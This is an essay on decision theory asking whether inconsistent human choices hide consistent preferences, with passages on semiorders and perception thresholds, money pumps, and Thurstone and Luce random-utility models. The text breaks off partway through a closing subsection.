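# Can human preferences be treated as consistent? Limits of discernibility, noise and conflicting utilities as explanations of inconsistent choice

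## What consistent preferences are, and how choices break the pattern

A preference is a ranking that an observer attributes to a person, who is said to like one option better than another. Most theories in economics and decision theory assume that a person's preferences form a single consistent order from best to worst, and much applied work tries to recover that order from what people choose. But people's choices are often inconsistent with one another. Whether something consistent still underlies them is an old question with several rival answers.

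The psychologist Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, imagined a customer who means to buy the plainest version of a compact car for $2,089. Power steering would bring the price to $2,167. The extra $78 seems negligible next to the price of a car, so he takes it. He adds a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64 by the same reasoning, and continues until he has every accessory and a bill of $2,593. But when he compares this car with the plain one, he prefers the plain one, because the extras together are not worth $504 to him. His choices form a cycle, since he has picked each car over the one before it and the first car over the last.

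A reversal is simpler. Someone offered the same bowl of fruit on two days takes the apple on Monday and the orange on Tuesday. Reversals are also common in surveys. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) reports that for at least 75 years, researchers have found that about a quarter of respondents answer differently when asked the same question twice, even if nothing relevant has changed and they do not remember the first time.

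### From a ranking to a utility function

A person strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when she ranks A above B. She is indifferent between them, written A ~ B, when she ranks them equally. Her preferences are asymmetric if, whenever she strictly prefers A to B, she does not also strictly prefer B to A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) counts asymmetry as part of what "prefer" means. Her preferences are transitive if, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. A full ranking requires indifference to be transitive too. Her preferences are complete if, for any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.

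Completeness may seem an odd requirement, since it is hard to see how anyone would rank a statue such as the Venus de Milo against an opera such as *Don Giovanni*. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, raise this example and reply that completeness applies only within a given set of options, so the theorist should include only things that the person can compare. This reply is fair for a theorist but less helpful to an experimenter, whose subjects will pick something from every pair whether or not they had ranked the two options.

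If a person prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, we can give each option a number equal to how many of the others it beats. A beats two, B beats one and C beats none, so u(A) = 2, u(B) = 1 and u(C) = 0. The preferred option in every pair has the higher number, and an assignment of numbers with that property is a utility function. This method works for any finite set of options because of transitivity. If she prefers X to Y, then X beats everything that Y beats, as well as Y itself, so its number is higher by at least one. Two options that she ranks equally beat exactly the same others, so they get the same number.

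Try it on a cycle, with A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A. Each option beats exactly one other, so the counts come out as a three-way tie, which is wrong about every pair. No cleverer assignment does better. It would need u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A), and then u(A) would have to be greater than itself. As Tversky puts the general result, transitivity is necessary for a utility function to exist, and for a complete preference over finitely or countably many options it is also sufficient. (Uncountable sets can cause trouble even for transitive preferences, but no experiment offers anyone an uncountable set.)

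Cycles can also easily arise by chance. Three options make three pairs, so a person who never declares a tie can answer in eight ways. Six of these are the strict rankings that Davidson and colleagues list for their example of timocracy, oligarchy and democracy. The other two are cycles, one in each direction. Someone who answers each pair by tossing a coin therefore produces a cycle one time in four and otherwise appears perfectly consistent.

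The numbers in a utility function of this kind only show the order of the options, so 100, 7 and 3 would do as well as 2, 1 and 0, and neither set measures pleasure. Economists once thought of utility as an amount of pleasure and derived preferences from it. After Vilfredo Pareto objected, in the early twentieth century, that nobody could measure such amounts accurately, they came to treat the ranking as basic and the numbers as a way of writing it down. If only the order matters, it makes no sense to call a difference in utility small. But explanations of inconsistent choice that appeal to limited perception or random error depend on some differences being small, so they need a scale on which the size of a difference means something. Theorists usually get one from choices among lotteries, which requires further assumptions about how people value risk.

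### What a choice shows about a preference

A choice is what a person picks on one occasion. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed, more or less, to define preference by choice and drop the reference to mental states. Economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though some still hold that preferences only summarise patterns of choice. Their opponents answer that a preference is a state of mind and a choice is an action. People also seem to have preferences between things they cannot choose between, such as the prizes in a lottery.

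Davidson and colleagues have a neater argument against identifying preferences with choices. Choices happen one at a time, so if each choice is itself a preference, each may reflect a momentary ranking that is consistent while it lasts. No series of choices could then establish how someone ranks more than two options. The definition therefore makes cycles impossible to prove, although it seemed to make them easy to find. Davidson and colleagues instead treat a preference as a disposition that lasts over some period, and choices as evidence for it. If a man picks A over B, B over C and C over A, his choices are evidence that his ranking is inconsistent. We would withdraw that conclusion if we learned that he had changed his mind about A and C after the first two choices.

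We can thus infer a cyclic preference from a cycle of choices only if we assume that the person picks X over Y only when she prefers X to Y, and that her preferences did not change between choices. We need the same assumptions to infer a breach of asymmetry from a reversal. Some choices do not reveal a preference, so one cycle or one reversal is not enough to refute consistent preferences. Experimenters often forbid the answer "I don't mind", as Tversky did. A subject who is indifferent among three gambles then has to pick one from each pair, and if she picks at random, she will produce a cycle in a quarter of cases. People also sometimes press the wrong key.

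Another way to defend consistency is to deny that the options were the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who politely declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket, but would take it if there were also an orange. Her preferences are consistent because taking the last piece of fruit and taking one of two are different options to her. Davidson and colleagues treat changes over time the same way, counting x today and x tomorrow as different options if the person values them differently.

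Describing outcomes more finely is legitimate in Erna's case, but a theorist who does it freely can make anyone's choices look consistent. The philosopher Gustafsson points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* that without some restriction on how finely we may describe outcomes, every sequence of choices is compatible with a ban on cycles. The same worry applies to any explanation that keeps a consistent preference underneath inconsistent choices, so there should be some choices it could not explain.

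People rarely notice cycles in daily life, but this is weak evidence that their preferences are consistent. Tversky observes that someone who has picked B over A and then C over B is normally committed to C and never goes back to compare it with A. Often A is no longer available. Even when a cycle is noticed, we can always attribute it to a change of taste between choices unless the choices are repeated.

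### Choice probability

A single choice settles little, so it makes sense to ask the same question again. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) had people choose between lotteries, one of which they would play for real, and asked some of the questions three times. When the repeats were far apart and unannounced, 90% of subjects gave different answers to the same question. When the repeats came in a row and subjects knew this in advance, 71% still did. Almost all the switching happened on questions where neither lottery was clearly better.

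People like this often don't have one option they always pick, so the useful quantity is a choice probability. The probability p(A,B) is the long-run share of occasions on which a person offered A and B picks A, so p(B,A) = 1 − p(A,B). Someone who always picks A has p(A,B) = 1, and someone who sometimes reverses has a value strictly between 0 and 1. The long run is an idealisation, so in practice p(A,B) has to be estimated from a limited number of choices. If a person picks A on 20 occasions out of 30, the best estimate is two-thirds, but if we treat the occasions as independent, a true value anywhere from just under a half to about 0.8 would fit the data reasonably well.

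Tversky proposed inferring preferences from these numbers by saying that a person prefers A to B when p(A,B) is greater than one-half. This is a substantial assumption, as a story from Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober's *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) shows. A doctoral student meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her a choice between two of three places on campus: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) or the coffee shop (C). After offering her each pair 30 times, he counts that she has picked A over B 20 times, B over C 20 times, and C over A 20 times. By Tversky's definition her preferences are cyclic, and the student begins to doubt her rationality.

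She explains that she always picks the place closer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building each day.

| Day | Places from nearest to farthest | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Wednesday | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Friday | C, A, B | A | C | C |

Each row is a consistent ranking, but the totals form a cycle because A beats B on two days out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Regenwetter and colleagues use this case to separate variability, where a person wants different things at different times, from structural inconsistency, where what she wants breaks a requirement such as transitivity.

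A choice probability therefore describes what a person does but not why. A p(A,B) of two-thirds might come from a steady preference for A with a slip on every third occasion, or from a preference that changes with the day of the week. We cannot tell which from a single pair of options. With three or more options we can, to some extent, because the explanations place different statistical conditions on how the probabilities relate to one another.

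### The money pump

The usual argument against cyclic preferences is known as the money pump, which Davidson and colleagues present as a story about a Mr. S. and a cynical head of department. Mr. S. can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each time the prestige outweighs a $500 difference in salary. But he prefers assistant to full, because the extra $1,000 outweighs rank.

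Suppose Mr. S. starts as an assistant professor. The head of department points out that Mr. S. would rather be an associate professor and offers to arrange it for $25. Mr. S. pays, then pays another $25 to become a full professor. But he would rather be an assistant professor than a full one, so the head of department offers to arrange that too, for a third $25. If Mr. S. accepts, he is back where he began, $75 poorer and with the same preferences, so the cycle can start again.

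The story assumes that a person who strictly prefers one option to another will pay something for the swap. Gustafsson argues that anyone who prefers X to Y must prefer it by some margin, so she should be willing to give up some amount, perhaps tiny, to have X instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that she must remain willing to pay no matter how much she has already paid. Mr. S. would lose money even if he made the first two swaps for nothing and paid only for the last, because he could have kept the same post for free.

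Davidson and colleagues also give a reason for concern that does not involve money. If Mr. S. must pick one post from all three, he will prefer another to whichever he picks, so he cannot use his preferences to decide. Philosophers dispute whether either argument shows that intransitive preferences are irrational. Both arguments also concern preferences that persist, and someone whose choices formed a cycle once by mistake may well refuse the third swap.

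It therefore matters which of four accounts of inconsistent choice is right. On the threshold view, a person has a consistent utility function but cannot notice differences below a certain size, so several steps too small to notice can add up to one that she does notice. On the noise view, her utility function is stable but random error enters each time she consults it, which matters most when two options are close. On the conflict view, she has several utility functions, each consistent in itself, and her choices go in circles or reverse because these functions favor different options. Finally, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) argue in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, from data on how quickly people choose, that some people have nontransitive preferences. On this view, the cycle is in the preference itself, and no consistent ranking underlies it.

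## Limits of discernibility: differences too small to notice

In 1939 the English economist Wallace Armstrong attacked the assumption that indifference is transitive. He imagined a series of combinations of bread and cheese, each with a little more bread and a little less cheese than the one before. Someone may be indifferent between each combination and the next but still prefer one end of the series to the other. Armstrong had studied psychology at Cambridge, and *Um desenvolvimento desviante na teoria da escolha* (Aggio, 2025) traces the argument to what students there learned about perception. Two patches of colour, for example, can look equally bright even though one is slightly brighter.

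Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, built a formal theory on this idea. In his example, a person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. There are 401 cups, numbered 0 to 400. Cup 0 has one cube, and each later cup has a hundredth of a cube more than the last, so cup 400 has five. She cannot tell any cup from its neighbour, so she is indifferent between them. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between cup 0 and cup 400, but she prefers cup 0. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, treats this as a version of the sorites paradox, in which adding one grain of sand never makes a heap, so it seems that no number of grains could.

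In standard economic theory, a person is indifferent when an extra slice of bread exactly makes up for some lost cheese, and this kind of indifference is transitive. The economist Tapas Majumdar argued in 1957 that Armstrong was describing a different relation, closeness, and that both theories could be right. According to Aggio, Armstrong replied that even if an exactly compensating trade exists, nobody could tell it from slightly different trades.

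### The semiorder

Psychologists have studied the limits of discernibility since the nineteenth century. Ernst Weber found that whether people notice an increase in a weight depends on how heavy it was to begin with. Someone who notices increases of 2% or more can feel 20 grams added to one kilogram, but needs 200 grams added to ten kilograms. The smallest difference a person notices is her discrimination threshold, or just noticeable difference.

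The threshold view of preference applies this idea to utility. Each option x has a utility u(x), and the person has a fixed threshold δ greater than zero. She prefers x to y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ. If the utilities differ by δ or less, she is indifferent.

Luce gave the name semiorder to the pattern of preference that results. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, reduced his axioms to three, which must hold for any options w, x, y and z:

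- She does not prefer any option to itself.
- If w ≻ x and y ≻ z, then w ≻ z or y ≻ x.
- If w ≻ x and x ≻ y, then w ≻ z or z ≻ y.

Anyone with a fixed threshold δ satisfies all three axioms. In the second axiom, w is more than δ above x, and y is more than δ above z. If z is no higher than x, then w is also more than δ above z. If z is higher than x, then y is more than δ above x. In the third, w is more than 2δ above y, so no option z can be within δ of both w and y.

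Scott and Suppes also proved the converse, that if preferences over a finite set of options satisfy the axioms, a utility function with a fixed threshold can represent them. Their method places the options on a scale one at a time, starting with the worst. With the threshold set at 1, each new option must be more than one unit above every option it is noticeably better than and no more than one unit above the rest. The axioms ensure that such a position always exists. For three cups of which only the best and the worst differ noticeably, the method gives 0, 1/2 and 4/3, so only the gap between the worst and the best exceeds 1.

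This makes the view testable, because we can find out whether preferences over a finite set of options form a semiorder just by checking the options four at a time. Jamison and Lau (1973), in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, similarly state conditions that a consumer's demand must meet if the preferences behind it form a semiorder.

### Why a threshold alone produces no cycle

People's inability to perceive small differences can explain intransitive indifference, but not intransitive strict preference. Suppose a person prefers one option to another only when its utility u is higher by more than δ, the largest difference she cannot notice. If she prefers A to B and B to C, then u(A) > u(B) + δ and u(B) > u(C) + δ. It follows that u(A) > u(C) + 2δ, so she also prefers A to C.

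Asymmetry holds for the same reason, since A and B cannot each be more than δ above the other. A strict cycle of three options would require u(A) > u(A) + 3δ, which is impossible. Transitivity also follows from the axioms alone. If w ≻ x and x ≻ z, the second axiom gives either w ≻ z or x ≻ x. The first axiom rules out x ≻ x, so w ≻ z.

Circles can mix strict preference with indifference, as the coffee example shows, but only if the indifferent steps outnumber the strict ones. Each strict step goes down by more than δ, and each indifferent step can climb back by at most δ. So if someone prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C, no fixed threshold can account for her preferences.

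If the threshold varies from pair to pair, even strict preferences can fail to be transitive. Some comparisons are harder than others, and a person might need a bigger difference to choose between two jobs in different countries than between two in the same town. Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 4, 2 and 0 for her, and her threshold is 1 for the pairs A–B and B–C but 5 for A–C. She then prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. Her strict preferences still contain no cycle, because she prefers one option to another only when it has the higher utility. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (Caliari and Petri, 2025) uses a general theorem that choices fit a threshold that depends on the set of options exactly when the strict preferences they reveal contain no cycle.

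### Where the cycles come from

Experimenters nevertheless observe cycles in people's choices. The threshold view can explain these cycles only by how people choose when they notice no difference in utility, and so are indifferent, but have to choose anyway. The simplest assumption is that they are equally likely to pick either option.

Suppose our coffee drinker prefers less sugar but notices only differences of more than one cube. If three cups have 1, 1.3 and 1.6 cubes, she cannot tell them apart and flips a coin for each pair. Her choices then have a 1/4 chance of forming a cycle, the same as for anyone who answers at random, and both directions of the cycle are equally likely.

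Now let cups A, B and C have 1, 1.8 and 2.6 cubes. She always picks A over C, because they differ by 1.6 cubes, and flips a coin for the other two pairs.

| A or B? | B or C? | A or C? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | Ranking A, B, C |
| A | C | A | Ranking A, C, B |
| B | B | A | Ranking B, A, C |
| B | C | A | Cycle |

The chance of a cycle is again 1/4, but every cycle now runs in the same direction, with B chosen over A, A over C and C over B. If she notices the difference in two or more of the three pairs, a cycle is impossible, because one cup then beats both others or loses to both. So with fair coins, a threshold never produces cycles in more than a quarter of cases for any three options. An experimenter who reliably finds more than that needs another explanation, or must assume that ties are broken differently.

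People can break ties by a rule rather than at random. If she chooses by the saucer whenever she cannot taste a difference, and C has a nicer saucer than B and B a nicer one than A, she will produce the same cycle every time. Tversky's car buyer does something similar when he ignores a small difference in price and chooses by the accessories. A rule of using a second feature only when the options do not differ noticeably on the first is called a lexicographic semiorder, and it is better understood as a conflict between two standards.

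Caliari and Petri give a general model of such choices. A person first keeps every option whose utility is within a threshold of the best one, and then picks from these at random, perhaps with equal chances. Offered A, B and C together, our drinker keeps A and B and picks each half the time. The threshold may also grow when there are more options to compare. If it grew to two cubes for three cups, she would keep C too and pick it a third of the time, although she never picks it when the only alternative is A. Horan's *Threshold Luce Rules* likewise combines Luce's threshold theory with Luce's later model of random choice.

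### How a third option reveals a hidden difference

When two cups taste the same to her, comparing each with a third can show which she ranks higher. She cannot tell cup 0 from cup 1. Cup 101 has 1.01 cubes more than cup 0, which she notices, but exactly one cube more than cup 1, which she does not. So she prefers cup 0 to cup 101 but is indifferent between cup 1 and cup 101, which shows that she ranks cup 0 above cup 1.

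Scott and Suppes define a ranking in this way. One option ranks at least as high as another if everything preferred to the first is also preferred to the second, and everything worse than the second is also worse than the first. For a semiorder this ranking is always complete and transitive, so there is a consistent order underneath the intransitive indifference, and we can recover it from her preferences. (The transitive core, a later proposal for finding the consistent part of someone's preferences, uses the same device.)

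With a threshold of one cube, this method ranks all 401 cups, but it needs a suitable third option for each comparison. If she noticed only differences of more than two and a half cubes, cups 150 to 250 would all remain tied, because no cup in the series differs enough from any of them for her to notice. We could add cups with more sugar or less, but only down to a cup with no sugar. The method also requires every answer to be reliable, which is hard to expect after dozens of tastings.

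### The threshold as a unit of utility

A threshold also provides a scale for comparing differences in utility without lotteries. Our drinker prefers cup 0 to cup 101, cup 101 to cup 202, and cup 202 to cup 303, so cup 0 must be more than three thresholds above cup 400. She is also indifferent between cups 0 and 100, 100 and 200, 200 and 300, and 300 and 400, so cup 0 can be at most four thresholds above cup 400. Every utility function that represents her preferences with the same δ must satisfy both bounds.

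Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, therefore call such a utility function "almost unique". If x is between four and five thresholds above y, and y is between one and two above z, we can say that she prefers x to y by more than y to z. Only the shape of the function within a single threshold remains arbitrary. Gilboa and Lapson (1995), in *Aggregation of Semiorders*, conclude that an ordinary ranking is not a good approximation to a semiorder. Any threshold above zero, however small, provides a unit for measuring strength of preference, but an ordinary ranking has a threshold of zero and so provides no unit.

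The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who had written about thresholds before Armstrong, objected in 1954 that thresholds alone do not make utility measurable. The count above gives a scale only if we assume that every threshold is the same size, and Luce's own theory lets the threshold vary with the level of utility. If we stretched one part of the scale and its thresholds together, the scale would still predict the same choices. Armstrong answered that he had never deduced his utility function from intransitive indifference alone, and had chosen it to fit "other empirical facts" as well. According to Dzhafarov and Colonius, even Gustav Fechner, who founded this kind of measurement in the nineteenth century, treated the number of just noticeable steps between two stimuli as only an approximate measure of the felt difference.

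If we accept the unit, we can try to use it to compare people. Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1881 that the smallest noticeable increase in pleasure should count the same whoever enjoys it. Argenziano and Gilboa derive a version of this from a principle they call Consistency, under which society should prefer a change that affects only one person exactly when that person does. Given some technical conditions, society must then add up everyone's utilities, each measured in that person's own thresholds. This seems sensible for money, since a starving person notices ten cents' worth of bread and someone who spends $500 a day may not notice another dollar. It seems less sensible for wine, because a connoisseur can taste many steps between a good bottle and an ordinary one, so he would get the good bottle even if he learned to taste the difference only because he could afford to. Argenziano and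 Gilboa reply that other people can learn too, and that a planner who looks ahead would give them some of the good wine now.

Adding up small changes across people raises another difficulty. Suppose one change benefits me by 0.8 of a threshold and another benefits you by 0.8. Society is indifferent to each alone, but together they come to 1.6 thresholds, so it should not be indifferent to both. *Two impossibility results for social choice under individual indifference intransitivity* proves that Consistency conflicts with the rule that society should be indifferent to two such changes together whenever it is indifferent to each alone. I would give up the rule, since the coffee example already shows that two negligible changes can add up to one that matters.

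### Exploitation in small steps

Someone with a threshold has no cycle of strict preferences, so the money pump that threatened Mr. S. does not work on her directly, but a slower version might. A trader could give her cup 0 and offer to swap it for cup 1, then cup 1 for cup 2, and so on. She is indifferent each time, so she may well agree. If she always does, after 400 swaps she has coffee with five cubes of sugar, and she will pay to get cup 0 back.

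She could protect herself by refusing any swap that she does not strictly prefer, but she would also turn down a long series of small improvements. A better defence is to remember the best cup she has held and refuse any that is noticeably worse. She would then stop at cup 100, having lost at most one threshold of utility.

Small losses can also be spread over many people. Argenziano and Gilboa consider a town of 100,001 people in which everyone else gives one person a cent. Nobody notices the missing cent, and the recipient gets $1,000. If society approves whenever someone noticeably gains and nobody noticeably loses, it should approve this transfer, and then approve it again with a different recipient. Society strictly prefers every step, but once everyone has had a turn, each person has paid $1,000 and received $1,000, so society is back where it began. Consistency avoids this cycle because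 it applies only when everyone else's holdings stay exactly the same.

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a harder case in 1990. A man called the self-torturer wears a device that passes electric current through his body, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never move down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he takes the money every week. By the end he is in such pain that he would gladly return all the money to be back at 0.

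No single threshold on utility can describe this case, although it looks like the effect of a threshold. He strictly prefers each setting, with its payment, to the one before. If those preferences came from a utility threshold δ, his utility would rise by more than δ a thousand times, and he would be very happy at setting 1,000. To produce his cycle, we have to give pain its own threshold and assume that he ignores any increase in pain he cannot feel.

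Suppose each $10,000 payment gives him one unit of utility, and the added pain of moving up to setting s takes away s/250 units. All the payments together give him 1,000 units, and all the pain takes away about 2,000. Every step past setting 250 leaves him worse off, but the added pain of a single step never takes away more than four units. If he cannot feel an increase in pain of less than five units, he will take every step.

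On this account, his underlying utility is consistent and he is making a mistake. He could discover the mistake by comparing 500 and 501 with a third setting, since some settings will feel different from 501 but not from 500. Quinn's advice was to pick a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, which here would be setting 250. But the account assumes that pain he cannot feel makes him worse off. Someone who denies this will say that each step really is an improvement and that his preferences themselves are cyclic.

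### No sharp threshold

In 1954 the psychologist Ward Edwards complained that Armstrong had misunderstood the just noticeable difference, which is a statistical concept. Psychologists typically define it as the smallest increase that a person detects at least 75% of the time. People still detect smaller increases, but less often. The historical study *Probabilising the consumer* points out that Georgescu-Roegen had already defined preference in terms of probabilities in 1936.

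The objection is right about the literal threshold. If our drinker had one and chose at random below it, she would pick the less sweet cup half the time when the cups differed by up to one cube and every time when they differed by more. An extra hundredth of a cube is unlikely to change her choices that much. Luce knew this and described his theory as a non-statistical analogue of the psychologists' concept. He later wrote that models of this kind are probably best seen as describing the central tendency of a random process.

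A weaker form of the semiorder model meets the objection. Suppose the probability that she picks x over y rises steadily with u(x) − u(y). We can then say that she "prefers" x to y when she picks it more than 75% of the time, which happens exactly when the difference in utility exceeds a certain amount. This relation is a semiorder, and so is the one we get with 60% or 90%. Argenziano and Gilboa describe a family of such semiorders, one for each probability. As the probability falls towards one-half, the utility threshold shrinks towards zero, and at one-half the relation is her full ranking.

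So no difference is too small to show up in her choices, if she makes enough of them. Suppose she picks the less sweet cup 75% of the time when the difference is one cube, and that this probability rises linearly from 50% when there is no difference. She would then pick cup 0 over cup 1 50.25% of the time, and distinguishing this from chance with 95% confidence would take about 150,000 choices. For practical purposes, she cannot tell the two cups apart. But a threshold of this sort only summarises the random error in her choices, and explaining those choices requires an account of the error itself.

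## Noise: a stable utility observed with random error

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone considered why people who repeatedly compare the same two specimens of handwriting do not always favour the same one. He inferred that a specimen makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it, and that people favour whichever makes the better impression at that moment. On this view, people have a just noticeable difference only because their impressions vary.

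The same idea applies to preferences. Each option x has a fixed true utility u(x). Whenever a person considers x, she gets a reading of u(x) plus a random error. The errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, so about two-thirds of her readings fall within σ of the true value. She picks the option with the higher reading.

### From utilities to choice probabilities

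When she compares x with y, her two readings differ by u(x) − u(y) plus the difference between the two errors. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of σ√2. She picks x when its reading is higher, which gives

p(x,y) = Φ((u(x) − u(y)) / (σ√2)).

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below z. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98. If two options have equal utility, she picks each half the time, and her choices become more predictable as the gap in utility grows.

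Thurstone called this Case V, the simplest of five versions. In the general version, each option has its own standard deviation, and the two errors in a comparison may be correlated, because someone in a generous mood will overrate both specimens. The general formula replaces σ√2 with √(σx² + σy² − 2rσxσy), where r is the correlation.

We can also use the formula to infer the difference in utility from how often she chooses each option. If she picks A over B 64% of the time, their utilities must differ by about half of σ. Random error thus provides a unit for utility, as the threshold did, and it has a similar weakness, because the size of the error can vary between options. Another of Thurstone's papers, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, describes three specimens, A, B and C, whose standard deviations grow by half at each step. People judge B better than A 71% of the time and C better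 than B 71% of the time, yet the gap between B and C is one and a half times as large as the gap between A and B.

Many researchers prefer a rule that is easier to calculate. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed it for paired comparisons in 1952, and Luce extended it to larger sets of options in 1959. Each option has a positive weight v, and p(x,y) = v(x) / (v(x) + v(y)), so an option with twice the weight of another wins two times in three. If we write each weight as v(x) = e^(u(x)/s), where s sets the amount of noise, the rule becomes

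p(x,y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y))/s)).

This is the logistic curve. AI developers also base reward models on it, which predict what people will prefer. With a suitable s, it never differs from Thurstone's curve by more than one percentage point, so no one could realistically collect enough choices from one person to tell the two curves apart.

### Reversals and cycles

Suppose a person's true utilities for three soups, A, B and C, are 1, 0.5 and 0, and σ is 1.

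| Pair | Gap in utility | Chance of picking the better soup | Chance of different answers if asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 64% | 46% |
| B and C | 0.5 | 64% | 46% |
| A and C | 1 | 76% | 36% |

The last column is 2p(1 − p), since she can switch in either order. Her preferences are stable, but on two of the three pairs she contradicts herself almost as often as someone choosing by coin toss.

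If she compares each pair once, with fresh readings for every comparison, she picks A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.638 × 0.638 × 0.240, or 9.8%. The opposite cycle has probability 10.0%, so about 20% of these three-comparison rounds produce a cycle. She gets all three pairs right in only 31% of rounds. Cycles become rarer as the differences in utility between the soups grow. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0 the rate falls to about 10%, and with 4, 2 and 0 it is below 1%.

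The chance of a cycle can never exceed 25%. Let p, q and r stand for p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(A,C), where A is the best soup and C the worst. The chance of a cycle is pq(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − q)r, which simplifies to pq − r(p + q − 1). A's utility exceeds C's by at least as much as it exceeds B's, so r is at least p. The chance of a cycle is therefore at most pq − p(p + q − 1), which equals p(1 − p) and is never more than 25%. The threshold view with fair coin flips has the same maximum, so a higher rate of cycles would count against both views.

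These cycles depend on her taking new readings for each comparison. If she reads each soup once and keeps the reading, her choices follow the order of three fixed numbers, so they form a ranking, though it is the true one only about 34% of the time. If she takes one reading of each soup every morning, her choices on Tuesday may contradict Monday's, but her choices within a day will never form a cycle. The choice probability for each single pair is the same whether she keeps her readings or takes new ones for each comparison.

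### Why the better option wins more often

In Thurstone's model, a person can choose very inconsistently, but she still picks the better option more than half the time, however large σ is and however small the difference in utility. Suppose A is better than B by some amount D. The difference between her two readings then follows a bell curve centred on D. She picks A whenever that difference is above zero, which includes the half of the curve above D and the part between zero and D.

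Repetition therefore recovers the true order. If she could average 100 readings of each soup, the standard deviation of each average would be a tenth of σ. An observer sees only her choices, but can count which soup she chooses more often. In the example, it takes about 33 repetitions to have a 95% probability that she chooses A over B most of the time, and nine for A over C.

The argument also works for errors that don't follow a bell curve. If the two errors are independent and have the same distribution, their difference is symmetric around zero, because swapping the errors changes only its sign. But the argument can fail if the options have errors of different shapes. Suppose A always gives a reading of 1, while B gives 1.1 six times out of ten and 0 otherwise. B averages 0.66 but wins 60% of comparisons. Averaging the readings would rank A first, but counting choices would rank B first.

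### Errors of valuation, slips and hidden causes

Thurstone's errors are errors of valuation, in which the person misjudges how much she would like something. Researchers also use "noise" for slips in carrying out a choice and for influences they cannot observe, and these behave differently.

The case for errors of valuation rests partly on an analogy with perception, which Woodford (2019) reviews in *Modeling Imprecision in Perception, Valuation and Choice*. In one experiment, people glanced at a reference array of typed Xs and a second array, and judged which had more. The share of correct answers rose smoothly with the difference in number. To be right 75% of the time, people needed a difference of about 3 when the reference array had 25 Xs, 12 when it had 100 and 32 when it had 400. Woodford explains this by assuming that the noise is constant on an internal scale that compresses large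 numbers.

Choices between gambles also seem to contain random error. In 1951 Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly offered people a gamble that cost five cents and paid a prize half the time. *Risk Aversion as a Perceptual Bias* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2017) points out that one subject accepted the gamble gradually more often as the prize rose. Without noise, the subject would always have refused the gamble below a certain prize and always accepted it above that prize, whatever their utility function.

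Woodford adds to Thurstone's picture that a person must infer an option's value from the noisy signal in their nervous system. If large prizes are rare, a signal of a large prize is probably an overestimate, so discounting it is sensible. Khaw and colleagues use this to explain why people turn down small bets at fair odds. In their model, someone who only wants as much money as possible will still refuse such bets more often than not. If they are right, noise can bias choices as well as scatter them, and the option a person chooses most often need not be the one they value most.

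A slip happens after a person has valued the options. Suppose someone knows that she likes A best and C least, but presses the wrong key in 5% of choices, whatever the options. One slip on the pair A and C is enough to make a cycle, so she produces one in about 5% of rounds. To reach the 20% of the soup example, she would have to slip on 27% of her choices, even when one option was far better than the other. People rarely choose a much worse option by mistake, so slips alone are a poor explanation of frequent cycles.

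The direction of the cycles also helps to identify their cause, provided we know the true order from other evidence. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, her slips would nearly always produce the cycle A over B, B over C and C over A, because the opposite cycle takes two slips. The coffee drinker who tossed a coin when the difference was below her threshold produced only the opposite cycle. Errors of valuation produce both cycles about equally.

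Choices that look random may involve no error. The adviser in Regenwetter and colleagues' example always picked the nearest meeting place, and her choices looked random only because the student did not know where she had been teaching. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, trace this interpretation to the economist Charles Manski, who held in 1977 that choice may be deterministic while the analyst has only partial information about it. They also describe people who vary their choices because they are indifferent, cannot compare the options or want to try something new. A diner who orders her second-favourite dish once in a hundred visits may be making a mistake or may be curious, and an analyst cannot tell which from her orders alone.

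When tastes fluctuate and people also make errors, the option someone chooses most often can differ from the one they prefer most often. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, describe an imaginary subject choosing between $5 for certain and an even chance of $10 or nothing. Her attitude to risk varies, and she prefers the certain $5 on 60% of occasions, yet she picks the gamble 53% of the time. Her errors are common when she is cautious, because the two options are then close in utility for her, and rare when she is bold, because the gamble then has much higher utility. As a result, more of her errors favour the gamble than the certain $5.

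### A threshold as a point on the curve

In Thurstone's model, the psychologists' 75% threshold is a gap in utility of 0.95σ, so doubling the noise in a person's readings doubles their threshold.

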